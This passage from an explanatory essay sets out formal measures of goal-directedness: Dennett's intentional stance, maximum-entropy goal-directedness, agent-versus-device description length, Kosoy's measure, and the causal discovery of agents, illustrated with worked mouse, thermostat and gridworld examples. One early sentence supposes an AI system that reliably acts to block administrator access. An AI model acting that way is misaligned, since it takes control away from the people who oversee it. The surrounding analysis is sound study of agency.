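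Dennett's opponents accept this about vending machines but not about people. Dennett imagines a man named Jones who is suddenly moved to another planet, where he sees a schmorse, an animal that looks just like a horse. The opponents insist that there is a fact about whether Jones now has a false belief about a horse or a true belief about a schmorse, even if nobody could find out which. Dennett thinks there doesn't have to be such a fact, and that we should interpret Jones by the same practical rules we use for the vending machine.

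Dennett supports this with a story about a person who wants to see the 25th century. The person sleeps in a capsule, inside a robot built to keep the capsule safe until 2401. The robot's goals are derived from the sleeper's. But natural selection built human bodies to preserve genes, so he concludes that human goals are derived too. If he is right, a machine's goals aren't unreal just because they came from elsewhere.

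The story works better against that argument about machines than against the intuition that human minds are special, which Dennett acknowledges he cannot refute in one chapter. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies to another of his essays and argues that he fails to show that human thoughts lack original intentionality. However, people can predict an AI system's behavior without settling much of this dispute. If a system reliably acts as if it wanted to block administrator access, administrators should expect to lose access whether or not its goal is original.

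### What this implies about language models

Interpretationism, or interpretivism, is the general view that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains its behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss its implications for language models. They defend the idea that a model is like a photocopier or a printing press, whose output inherits its meaning from text that people wrote. They then present cases that this idea has trouble explaining, and consider whether models might have beliefs and desires of their own. Interpretationism allows this without requiring that a model be conscious or that its beliefs correspond to any specific internal state.

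The philosopher David Chalmers similarly writes that if interpretivism is correct, language models plausibly have beliefs and desires (quoted in Congdon, 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*).

Other philosophers ask for more than good predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, investigate whether language models have internal representations and dispositions to act. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have literal meaning only if the right kind of intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. An interpretationist would dispute the second premise and look for evidence in how well attributing such intentions predicts the model's behavior.

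It is also unclear which system we should attribute the beliefs and desires to. The same language model may play a patient tutor in one conversation and a villain in another, and no single set of desires will predict its behavior in both. An interpretationist can treat each conversation as a separate agent.

This leaves open how good a prediction has to be for a system to count as pursuing a goal. MEG doesn't set a threshold, but it gives observers a number to which they can apply one.

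### Building the score

To calculate MEG, an observer first draws a causal model of the situation. In the example from MacDermott and colleagues, the model has three variables: the side the cheese is on (S), the mouse's move (D) and whether the mouse gets the cheese (T). Arrows run from S to D, because the mouse observes the cheese, and from both S and D to T. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it, and the table for D is the mouse's policy.

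This kind of model, called a causal Bayesian network, also predicts the effects of interventions. If a mouse that always goes toward the cheese moves left, we can infer that the cheese is on the left. If an experimenter pushes the mouse left, we can infer nothing about where the cheese is, and the mouse will get it half the time.

The observer then picks one variable to treat as a decision (here D) and one or more to treat as targets (here T), and adds a utility function over the target, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The utility function is a hypothesis about the mouse, and the rest of the procedure tests how well it predicts the mouse's decision.

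A mouse can want cheese and be bad at getting it, so knowing that it wants cheese is not enough by itself to predict how often it will succeed. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success. In this example, a policy's expected utility can be anything from −1 to +1, and for each value the observer finds the most random policy that achieves it.

Suppose the value is 0.6, which means getting the cheese 80 percent of the time. One mouse could do this by going toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, whichever side it is on. Another could always go toward the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60 percent of the time when it is on the right. The standard measure of randomness is entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability of each action taken. The first mouse's entropy is 0.50 and the second's is 0.34, so the observer predicts the first mouse's policy.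 Wanting cheese gives a mouse no reason to do better on the left, so a prediction based on that goal should not assume that it will.

Repeating this for every level of success gives a set of policies, Π_U. For a single decision, these are the Boltzmann policies of the previous section, with one value of the rationality parameter β for each level of success.

Finally, the observer checks how well each policy in the set predicts the real system. A prediction earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that the system took. The observer averages this over the system's behavior, subtracts what a uniform guess would earn, and keeps the best result:

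MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the system's real policy, and E_π is an average over what happens when the system follows π. The sum runs over all decisions D. Pa_D stands for the variables that point to D, which the system observes when it makes that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. With natural logarithms, the score is in nats.

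### The mouse's score

Take a mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. A Boltzmann policy with utilities of +1 and −1 goes toward it with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

This equals 0.8 when β = ln 2, or about 0.69. (The value was 1.39 in the previous section because the two outcomes were then only 1 apart in utility, and now they are 2 apart.) The policy gives a probability of 0.8 to what the mouse does 80 percent of the time, and a probability of 0.2 to what it does otherwise. It therefore earns

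0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A uniform guess earns ln(1/2), or about −0.69. The difference is 0.19 nats, which is the mouse's score.

For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the best prediction has an infinite β and assigns a probability of 1 to every move the mouse makes. The log of that probability is ln 1 = 0, so this mouse scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

The same calculation gives a score for any other mouse that does equally well on both sides:

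| Moves toward the cheese | Expected utility | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.69 |

A mouse that succeeds 80 percent of the time is more than halfway from random to perfect in utility, but its MEG is only 28 percent of the maximum. The score is lower because MEG, as MacDermott and colleagues interpret it, measures the evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. If a mouse goes toward the cheese 40 times in 50, the evidence adds up to about 9.6 nats, so the record is about 15,000 times as probable under the Boltzmann policy as under coin flipping. If the mouse succeeds 55 percent of the time, 50 moves will typically favor the goal-directed policy by a factor of only about 1.3.

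An observer who doesn't know the policy can average over recorded moves instead. The score tends to be too high if the record is short, because the observer picks the β that best fits those same moves. A mouse that flips a coin and happens to find the cheese six times in ten gets a score of 0.02 instead of 0.

A system can be perfectly predictable and still score zero. A mouse that always goes left goes toward the cheese exactly half the time, so any β other than zero makes the predictions worse. The lopsided mouse above scores 0.19, the same as the even one, although someone who knew its whole policy would beat a uniform guess by 0.36 nats. The cheese explains about half of what is predictable about this mouse, and its habit of going left explains the rest.

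Larger problems need an algorithm to find the best β. MacDermott and colleagues show that this is the β at which the modeled system gets the same expected utility as the real one. The algorithm adjusts β the way maximum causal entropy IRL adjusts its feature weights. At β = 0.5, for example, the modeled mouse averages 0.46 and the real one averages 0.6, so the algorithm raises β. It cannot get stuck at a false peak, because predictive accuracy has only one peak as β varies. But the observer must be able to run different policies in the environment, so a recording of the system's behavior is not enough. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the calculation may be infeasible in very complex environments.

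### Rescaling the utility function

Utility functions have no natural scale, so a measure of goal-directedness should give the same result whether the cheese is worth 1 or 100, and MEG does. The most random policy with an expected utility of 0.6 is also the most random policy with an expected utility of 1.2 once every utility is doubled. The set of policies and the score stay the same, while β falls from 0.69 to half that.

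A simpler measure would skip the set of policies and test how well the model used in maximum causal entropy IRL, with β fixed at 1, predicts behavior from the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues show that this measure depends on the scale of the utilities. The model gives the mouse an 88 percent chance of going toward the cheese when the utilities are +1 and −1, and a 98 percent chance when they are +2 and −2. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, doubling the utilities improves the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse appears more strongly directed at the same goal.

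For a mouse that succeeds 80 percent of the time, doubling the utilities reverses the result. With the original utilities, the goal predicts the mouse's behavior better than a uniform guess by 0.17 nats. With the doubled utilities, it does worse than a uniform guess by 0.13 nats, because the model now assigns very little probability to failure and the mouse still fails 20 percent of the time. An observer using this measure could conclude that the mouse cares about cheese or that it doesn't, depending on an arbitrary choice of units.

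Scale invariance also helps when the utility function is unknown. For example, an observer may suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score that any utility function over the target variables achieves. Because scale doesn't matter, the mouse example requires trying only three utility functions: one that favors getting the cheese, one that favors missing it and one that is indifferent.

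### The highest and lowest scores

The score is at most the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. The limit is ln 2, or 0.69, for one choice between two options, ln 4, or 1.39, for one choice among four, and 6.93 for ten choices between two options. Larger problems allow more evidence of a goal, so two raw scores are comparable only if the systems had similar choices. Dennett estimated that an observer taking the intentional stance can usually rule out about 90 percent of the legal moves in chess. If the remaining moves are equally likely, this amounts to ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, per move.

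A system gets the maximum score if its policy is the only optimal one. Suppose a mouse can go in four directions and only one leads to cheese. If it always gets the cheese, it scores 1.39. If two directions lead to cheese and the mouse always takes the same one, it scores only 0.69, because we can't predict which of the two it will take just from knowing that it wants cheese.

The lowest possible score is zero, because the set always includes the uniform policy and the observer can choose it. Every system scores zero for a goal that it cannot affect. Suppose the observer hypothesizes that the mouse wants the experimenter to put the cheese on the left. Nothing the mouse does changes where the cheese is, so all policies have the same expected utility. The observer's only prediction is then the most random policy, which is the uniform one, so the prediction is no better than the uniform policy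 and the score is zero.

The same reasoning resolves the problem that the flat utility function posed for inverse reinforcement learning. A flat utility function always scores zero under MEG because it doesn't help predict behavior. Dennett's lectern also scores zero if staying put is its only option, since ln 1 = 0.

### Systems that do the opposite

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, the same as a mouse that always succeeds, because the set of policies includes those with negative β. At β = −ln 2, for instance, the model predicts that the mouse will go toward the cheese 20 percent of the time. Scale invariance also implies this result, because it holds for negative multipliers, and multiplying a utility function by −1 turns wanting cheese into wanting to avoid it.

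MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely the system's performance is to be an accident. A mouse that misses the cheese every time is no more likely to be moving at random than one that always gets it. MEG also avoids part of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because an observer can measure how much the cheese matters to the mouse's behavior without deciding whether the mouse loves it or hates it.

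The direction sometimes matters, as when someone wants to know whether an AI assistant serves its user's interests and would not want a high score for one that reliably harms the user. MacDermott and colleagues describe a signed variant that multiplies the score by −1 if the system does worse than random on the utility function. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 20 percent of the time then scores −0.19 for the goal of getting it and +0.19 for the goal of avoiding it. The sign makes no difference if the observer searches for the best utility function over whether the mouse gets the cheese, because the search includes both goals and picks the one with the positive score.

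### A thermostat's score

A thermostat shows how much the score depends on using random behavior as the rival explanation. Suppose a room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, and the thermostat makes it comfortable by turning the heater on when it is too cold and off when it is too warm. The causal model is the same as the mouse's, with the temperature in place of the cheese's position and comfort in place of getting the cheese. The thermostat therefore scores 0.69 nats, the same as the perfect mouse. Over a thousand such decisions it would score 693 nats, although it would only be repeating the same task.

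The rule "on when cold, off when warm" also predicts the thermostat's behavior perfectly without mentioning a goal, but MEG does not compare the goal with that rule. A high score shows that a goal predicts behavior better than chance, though a short mechanical rule may predict it just as well.

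## Comparing the lengths of goal-based and mechanical descriptions

A thermostat gets the highest possible score under MEG because its goal only has to predict its behavior better than random choice does. Under a harder test, the observer calls a system an agent only if a goal plus a planner describes its behavior more briefly than a mechanical input-output rule does.

Suppose a mouse always takes the shortest path to the cheese in a maze of 100 squares. An input-output rule has to give one of four directions for every square, which takes 2 bits per square, or 200 bits in total. A goal-based description has to name the cheese square, which takes about 7 bits, and include a planner that finds the shortest path. If the planner takes 100 bits, the goal-based description is shorter, at about 107 bits. In a maze of 25 squares, the rule is shorter because it needs only 50 bits, while the planner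 still takes 100. But an observer who already has a planner, and doesn't count its length, will call the mouse an agent in both mazes.

### Lengths and probabilities

An efficient code uses short strings for common things. Morse code, for example, uses one dot for "e" and four signs for "q". The best code uses −log₂ p bits, or −ln p nats, for something with probability p, so an event with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, or 2.08 nats. The hypothesis that makes the behavior most probable therefore also encodes it most briefly, and an observer can compare descriptions without writing them out.

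The length of the hypothesis also counts. *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)*, a page of notes on the statistical method behind this idea, says to minimize the length of the model plus the length of the data given the model. The notes also give reasons to doubt the method, one of which is that somebody has to choose the code in which models are written. That choice can determine whether the goal-based or the mechanical description of a system is shorter, and so whether the system counts as pursuing a goal.

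### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison into a probability that a system is an agent. It starts with three informal examples. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws predict the path directly. AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves in the board game Go, simply reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state.

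The calculation uses two mixtures, which are weighted averages of many hypotheses. The device mixture averages over input-output rules d, and the agent mixture averages over utility functions u:

M_d(actions | observations) = Σ w_d · d(actions | observations)

M_g(actions | observations) = Σ w_u · π_u(actions | observations)

The weights w in each mixture add up to 1, and π_u is the policy of an agent that wants u. Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior probability, so Bayes' rule yields

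P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

If the agent mixture encodes the behavior in one nat less than the device mixture, the odds that the system is an agent are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. A difference of ten nats raises the odds to about 22,000 to 1.

Agents make mistakes, so π_u is an epsilon-greedy policy. It takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the other actions with probability ε. Unlike a Boltzmann policy, it treats all mistakes alike, however costly they are. Nobody knows ε in advance, so Orseau and colleagues average over every value from 0 to 1. If there are two options and one is always better, a system that picks the better one k times in T gets a probability of

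1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, k)]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T.

Suppose the mouse at the center of the small grid has gone to the cheese ten times out of ten, five times on each side. If cheese is the only goal considered, M_g is 1/11. For the device, Orseau and colleagues use a table with a separate, unknown set of action probabilities for each situation. Here the situations are "cheese on the left" and "cheese on the right", and each contributes a factor of 1/6, so M_d is 1/36. The probability that the mouse is an agent is then 77 percent. M_g is larger because the goal-based description has one unknown number, the error rate, while the table has two.

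If the mouse instead goes left all ten times, the device mixture still gives 1/36, but M_g drops to 1/2,772 because only five of the moves were toward the cheese. The probability that the mouse is an agent is then about 1 percent. This improves on MEG, which gives this mouse the same score as one that flips a coin.

However, both results depend on which hypotheses the observer lists. If the observer adds a second goal, being on the left square, and gives each goal a weight of one half, the probability that the mouse that always goes left is an agent becomes 62 percent. If the observer instead replaces the table with a single mechanical rule, "move toward the smell", with an unknown error rate, that rule gives the cheese-seeking mouse's behavior a probability of 1/11, the same as the goal does. The probability that this mouse is an agent then falls from 77 percent to 50 percent.

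### The gridworld runs

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a walled grid containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The experimenters chose its moves. A device could respond only to its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, so there were 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal and planned using the whole map.

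The table gives the length of each description in nats, so lower is better.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device, by over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, by about 900 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, by about 100,000 to 1 |
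| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

The third row is encouraging because the method detected a goal in a system that pursued it badly. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which outweighs the detours. They also extend the method to systems that switch goals partway.

In the random run, guessing uniformly among the four directions encodes the hundred moves in 100 ln 4, or 138.6 nats, which is shorter than either description. Neither hypothesis explains the moves better than random guessing, yet the calculation gives a 92 percent probability that the triangle is a device, because it assumes that every system is either an agent or a device. An observer should therefore compare each description with random guessing, as MEG does, before relying on the odds.

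In another run, the triangle went straight ahead until it met a wall and then turned. The device description was again favored. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but that it seems to lose its agency once one sees the simple rule. But their calculation allowed only the four balloons as goals, so the run shows that the simple rule beats "it wants a balloon", not that it beats "it wants to avoid walls". Nor could any goal have explained running in circles, except by treating most of the moves as mistakes.

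With only four equally weighted goals, specifying one takes ln 4, or about 1.4 nats. An observer who allowed every goal expressible in some language would cover more of the goals a system might have, but would have to decide how many nats each one takes to specify.

### How the prior decides the verdict

Solomonoff's universal prior is the obvious way to set the penalties for length. It covers every computable hypothesis and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a hypothesis that is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less probable. If an ℓ-bit program predicts the system correctly, the weighted mixture of all hypotheses loses at most ℓ bits more than that program in total, however long the observation lasts. Orseau and colleagues conclude that the prior's bias soon vanishes as evidence accumulates.

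That is true of predictions but not of the verdict. A planner is itself a program, so one of the devices in the mixture is a planner with a goal written into it. Orseau and colleagues call the planner an interpreter and note that describing an agent as a device adds at most the interpreter's length to the description. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, the goal-based description can be at most 1,000 bits shorter than the mechanical one. In a programming language with planning built in, the interpreter might take 10 bits, and the odds in favor of an agent could then never rise much above 1,000 to 1.

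A mechanical description can also be turned into a goal-based one by adding a few lines that reward whatever the device would do, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs. Apart from the small extra length needed to allow for mistakes, the lengths of the two descriptions of a deterministic system therefore differ by a limited amount, which depends on the programming language. Once both mixtures have learned to predict the system, further observation barely helps to tell them apart.

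One possible solution is to use a speed prior, which penalizes programs for their running time as well as their length. A device with a planner inside is then penalized for all the planning it does, so translating an agent into a device adds a large penalty. But the agent hypothesis receives no penalty for planning, because the observer's formula already contains the optimal policy for each goal, so almost anything could look like an agent.

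Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ, which counts its length twice. Suppose a 20-bit goal and a device with an effective length of 30 bits predict a system equally well. The original weight favors the goal by about 1,000 to 1, counting the goal's length twice favors the device by the same margin, and counting it one and a half times produces a tie. The system's behavior provides no evidence for one of these multipliers over another.

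Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the result a subjective probability and suggesting that a prior could also reflect an observer's computing power and knowledge of the world. This is reasonable for deciding which description a particular observer should use. It is less satisfactory when two laboratories want to know whether the same AI system is an agent, since they could get different answers if their software has different planners built in.

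### How rare or difficult the achievement is

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, applies Bayes' rule to goals without any device hypothesis. The purpose is ethical. A utilitarian who wants to satisfy everyone's preferences needs to know which things in the world have preferences, and physics doesn't come with a list of agents. Oesterheld works with cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule, and asks how probable it is that a structure str in the grid has the utility function u:

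P(u | str) = P(str | u) · P(u) / P(str)

P(u) is a simplicity prior, which assigns lower probability to goals tailored to the structure. P(str | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted u would choose that structure. Oesterheld treats "u is the structure's goal" and "whoever chose the structure wanted u" as the same hypothesis, even if nobody chose it. If many other structures would serve u just as well, each is less likely to be the one chosen, so the structure's success is weaker evidence that u is its goal. This is why we don't conclude that things want to increase entropy, even though entropy keeps increasing around them.

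Suppose someone picks a rock from a thousand objects, and the rock blocks a pipe. The prior odds are 1 to 100 that this person wanted the pipe blocked rather than being indifferent to everything. If 500 of the objects would block the pipe, someone who wanted it blocked would pick this rock with probability 1/500, and someone indifferent would pick it with probability 1/1,000, so the odds rise only to 1 to 50. If only this rock would block the pipe, the probabilities are 1 and 1/1,000, and the odds become 10 to 1 in favor of the goal.

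Oesterheld relies on meaningless structures getting a high probability only for constant utility functions, which represent indifference. Indifference therefore partly fills the role that devices have for Orseau and colleagues. But a mechanical structure can be far from random, and Oesterheld's formula has no separate category for it. Oesterheld also acknowledges that the priors are subjective and that the result can't be computed.

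Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, instead asks how complicated a system would have to be to do as well. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, proposes the following measure, where K is the length of the shortest program for something:

g(π) = max over U, M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

U is a utility function and M determines the agent's prior expectations about its environment. The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π according to U and those expectations. If the shortest such policy takes 2,000 bits and the goal and expectations take 300, the system scores at least 1,700.

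A goal that merely rewards whatever the system does gives a score of about zero, because describing the goal takes about as many bits as describing the policy itself. Making a program longer than it needs to be doesn't raise the score either. If a million lines of code only make a robot stand still, the shortest policy that does as well is "stand still", so the score is near zero. Kosoy notes that the score for any computable policy is at most about K(π). One can think of the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

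The interpreter seems to undermine this measure too, since "do whatever is best for U" is a short description. Kosoy answers that the expectations are a universal prior, which no program can compute exactly. No program can therefore plan perfectly with it, and planning better can take ever longer programs. Switching programming languages changes the score by at most a constant, which matters little if the score is large. However, nobody can compute the score. Kosoy expects to replace both the prior and the measure of complexity with versions that account for limited computing power.

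Kosoy also disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann about whether behavior can reveal a goal. Kosoy accepts that there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock, but thinks the best-scoring goals for a highly agentic policy might agree closely with one another. The first precise version of this conjecture was false, though other versions may be true. Kosoy's measure also assumes from the start that the system is good at getting what it wants, so a mouse that reliably does what it hates would score highly for a goal that is the opposite of what it wants.

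A related score leaves out the length of the goal's description. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel define an agent's intelligence as −log of the probability that a randomly chosen policy does at least as well. If the mouse's four deterministic policies are equally likely, always getting the cheese scores 2 bits, since only one policy in four does that well. Always going left scores 0.4 bits, and always running away scores 0. MEG, by contrast, gives running away the same score as getting the cheese.

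### Compressing the outcome

Compression can also apply to what a system brings about. John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, fixes a code for describing states of the world and says that a system optimizes if it moves the world into a state with a shorter description in that code. Someone who builds a house from a pile of lumber is optimizing in this sense if the code gives short descriptions to worlds with houses.

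Wentworth proves that minimizing the average description length of the outcome is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. For a utility function U, the proof uses the code that gives the shortest average descriptions when each outcome x has probability proportional to e^U(x). If a mouse has a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, these probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the descriptions take 0.13 and 2.13 nats. The average is 0.13 nats for a mouse that always succeeds, 0.53 for one that succeeds 80 percent of the time, and 1.13 for one that moves at random. In each case, the average length is 1.13 minus the expected utility, so shortening it raises expected utility by the same amount.

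The average length is also the sum of the entropy of the outcome and a measure of how far the actual distribution of outcomes is from the one the code is ideal for. A system that can't reduce the entropy can shorten the average length only by bringing those two distributions closer together.

This equivalence doesn't help an observer decide whether a system is an agent. Every utility function, including "be on the left square", has a matching code, so choosing a code amounts to choosing a goal. Even the flat utility function matches a code, one in which the descriptions of all outcomes are equally long. The mouse that always goes left compresses the world perfectly in one code and not at all in another, and Wentworth's result gives no reason to prefer either code.

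### Too little to compress, and the rock in the pipe

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to defining agents by compression. One is that a very simple system leaves nothing to compress. The mouse has only four deterministic policies, so 2 bits are enough to identify the one it follows. A description that includes both a goal and a planner will not be shorter than that, even if the mouse does want cheese.

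MacDermott and colleagues give a single choice between two options a score of up to 0.69 nats, but this measures only the gain over random choice, so it doesn't answer the objection. A better reply is to observe the mouse in many mazes. The rule gets longer with every maze, while the planner and the goal stay the same length, so the goal-based description eventually becomes the shorter one. If the system faces only one choice between two options, a defender of compression has to accept that it isn't an agent, or that the question has no useful answer. This seems tolerable, because in that case knowing the goal adds nothing to what we can predict from the rule. Kenton and colleagues would not accept it, since even a simple policy may adapt when circumstances change.

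Their other objection is that compression considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, so an observer might classify it as an agent. Oesterheld's formula can make this mistake, as the odds of 10 to 1 show, because a perfect fit is what we would expect if somebody had chosen the rock as a plug. The comparison between agents and devices handles the rock better, because "it stays where it is" is about as short as a description can be, and no goal will give a shorter one. Kosoy's measure gives the rock a score near zero for the same reason.

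The rock is a weak example, but the objection behind it is stronger and depends on whether a system with complicated behavior could be optimal by accident. Pure luck is very unlikely to produce such a system. A table of a hundred random choices between two options matches the optimal table with probability 2^−100, or about 1 in 10³⁰.

Copying is a much more realistic possibility. Suppose somebody records the moves of a cheese-seeking mouse in a hundred mazes and loads the list into a toy mouse. The toy makes the same moves in those mazes, so every method in this section that uses only their moves classifies the two mice the same way. "It wants cheese" is the shorter description of both. To tell them apart, an observer has to move the cheese and see which mouse changes course, a test close to the one Kenton and colleagues propose.

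## Testing with causal models whether a system adapts

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A mouse that wants cheese is an agent by this definition, but a toy that replays its recorded moves is not. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit also qualifies, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe would keep its shape if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. To apply the definition, an observer has to run experiments or reason about what they would show.

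### The mouse on ice

In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse starts on the middle of three icy squares and chooses to go left or right. It lands on the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse cannot see the cheese before it moves, and it gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise.

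The causal model has three object-level variables, which describe what happens in a single trial: the direction the mouse chooses, the square it lands on and the utility it gets. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the landing square is the 0.75, the mechanism for the utility is the 0.9, and the mechanism for the direction is the mouse's policy.

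An experimenter can intervene before or after the mouse settles on a policy. Suppose the mouse plays every day and can learn only from earlier days. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left on one day, after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse will still go right, as it learned to, and probably miss the cheese. This failure isn't evidence about what the mouse wants, because the mouse had no way to know the cheese had moved. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese mostly on the left from the first day, the mouse can learn this and choose its policy accordingly. Only this second kind of intervention, which changes a mechanism, tests whether the system adapts.

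If the mouse aims right, it gets the cheese by landing on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left. The probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The same calculation gives the best action under other conditions:

| Chance of landing where it aims | Chance the cheese is on the right | Success if it aims right | Success if it aims left | Best action |
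|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 58% | 42% | Right |

The mouse's best action changes if the cheese moves or if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the wrong side. In both cases, a mouse that wants cheese will switch, but one that goes right out of habit will not. In the last row, a milder change to the ice leaves the best action the same, so experimenters can't conclude that a mouse that keeps going right is acting out of habit.

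### Finding out what the mouse is after

The mouse responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese, but presumably it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of response by cutting connections in the causal model.

If the experimenter delivers cheese with the same probability wherever the mouse lands, a mouse that wants cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, because its position no longer affects what it gets. This shows that it adjusted to the ice only as a means of getting cheese. The same test can't be applied to the cheese itself, because the cheese is the mouse's utility and nothing in the model lies downstream of that. In a second check, the experimenter makes the mouse land on a random square whatever it chooses. If the mouse then stops responding to where the cheese usually is, its earlier response depended on what its choice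 could achieve.

When a response passes both checks, Kenton and colleagues draw a *terminal* edge, an arrow from the mechanism of the thing valued to the system's policy. Of the arrows from the cheese and the ice to the mouse's policy, only the one from the cheese is terminal.

Their first algorithm finds all the arrows. For each ordered pair of variables, mechanisms included, it varies the first, holds all the others fixed and checks whether the second changes. The mouse example has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test. The algorithm then runs the two checks on each arrow between mechanisms. A second algorithm uses the results to label the variables. A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal edge and a utility if its mechanism sends one. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. If no mechanism responds to any other,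 the system contains no agents.

Kenton and colleagues prove that these algorithms recover the correct description under several assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every change and must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. The experimenter must also be able to set each mechanism at will. The proof thus assumes ideal agents and shows that the algorithms find them, so it gives less assurance about systems that don't meet these assumptions. Any difference in behavior produces an arrow, so a mouse that goes right 70 percent of the time before the cheese moves and 69 percent afterward would count as responding. The second algorithm also merges agents that share a goal. If a robot helps a person and both have the same utility, it assigns all their decisions to one agent.

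### Thermostats and trained policies

Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat as an agent, because it does not adapt when somebody replaces its heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. The system made up of the thermostat and the process that created it therefore does adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count that system as an agent.

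Suppose an engineer uses reinforcement learning to train a program on the icy grid until it reliably goes right, then freezes it so that it learns nothing more. If the cheese moves to the left, the frozen program still goes right. If the engineer trains it again with the cheese on the left, it learns to go left. By this definition, the training process is an agent but the frozen program in general is not, and the same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning.

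Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. But including the creator also makes the test easy to pass. A carpenter who cuts a wedge to hold a door open would have cut a thicker one for a wider gap, so the wedge and the carpenter together adapt too. Including the creator explains why an object suits its purpose. Someone who has already installed the thermostat, however, needs to know what it will do if the heater changes, so the verdict on the thermostat alone is the useful one for them.

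An engineer could add a second rule that reverses the thermostat's behavior whenever it detects a cooler. The thermostat would then pass this test but fail the next one, perhaps when somebody opens a window. Each extra rule covers one more change, which raises the question of what a system would need to cope with nearly all of them.

### What broad adaptation requires

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that a system that can adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. They consider a system that finds out what has changed and must then choose well without further training, like a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar drug.

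The proof recovers the model from the points at which the system's decision changes. Suppose the mouse is no longer on ice, so it always lands where it aims. The experimenter tells the mouse that, before it moves, they will put the cheese on the left with probability r and otherwise leave the cheese where it was. The cheese is then on the right with probability 0.9(1 − r), so the best action switches from right to left when r passes 4/9. An observer who doesn't know how often the cheese starts on the right can raise r until the mouse switches, then calculate that probability as 0.5 / (1 − 4/9) = 0.9.

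Richens and Everitt show that, in almost every environment their theorem covers, combining such interventions recovers all the causes that affect the system's utility and the strength of each. If the system is slightly less than optimal, the recovered model has a small error that grows in proportion to the shortfall, and it may omit weak causal links.

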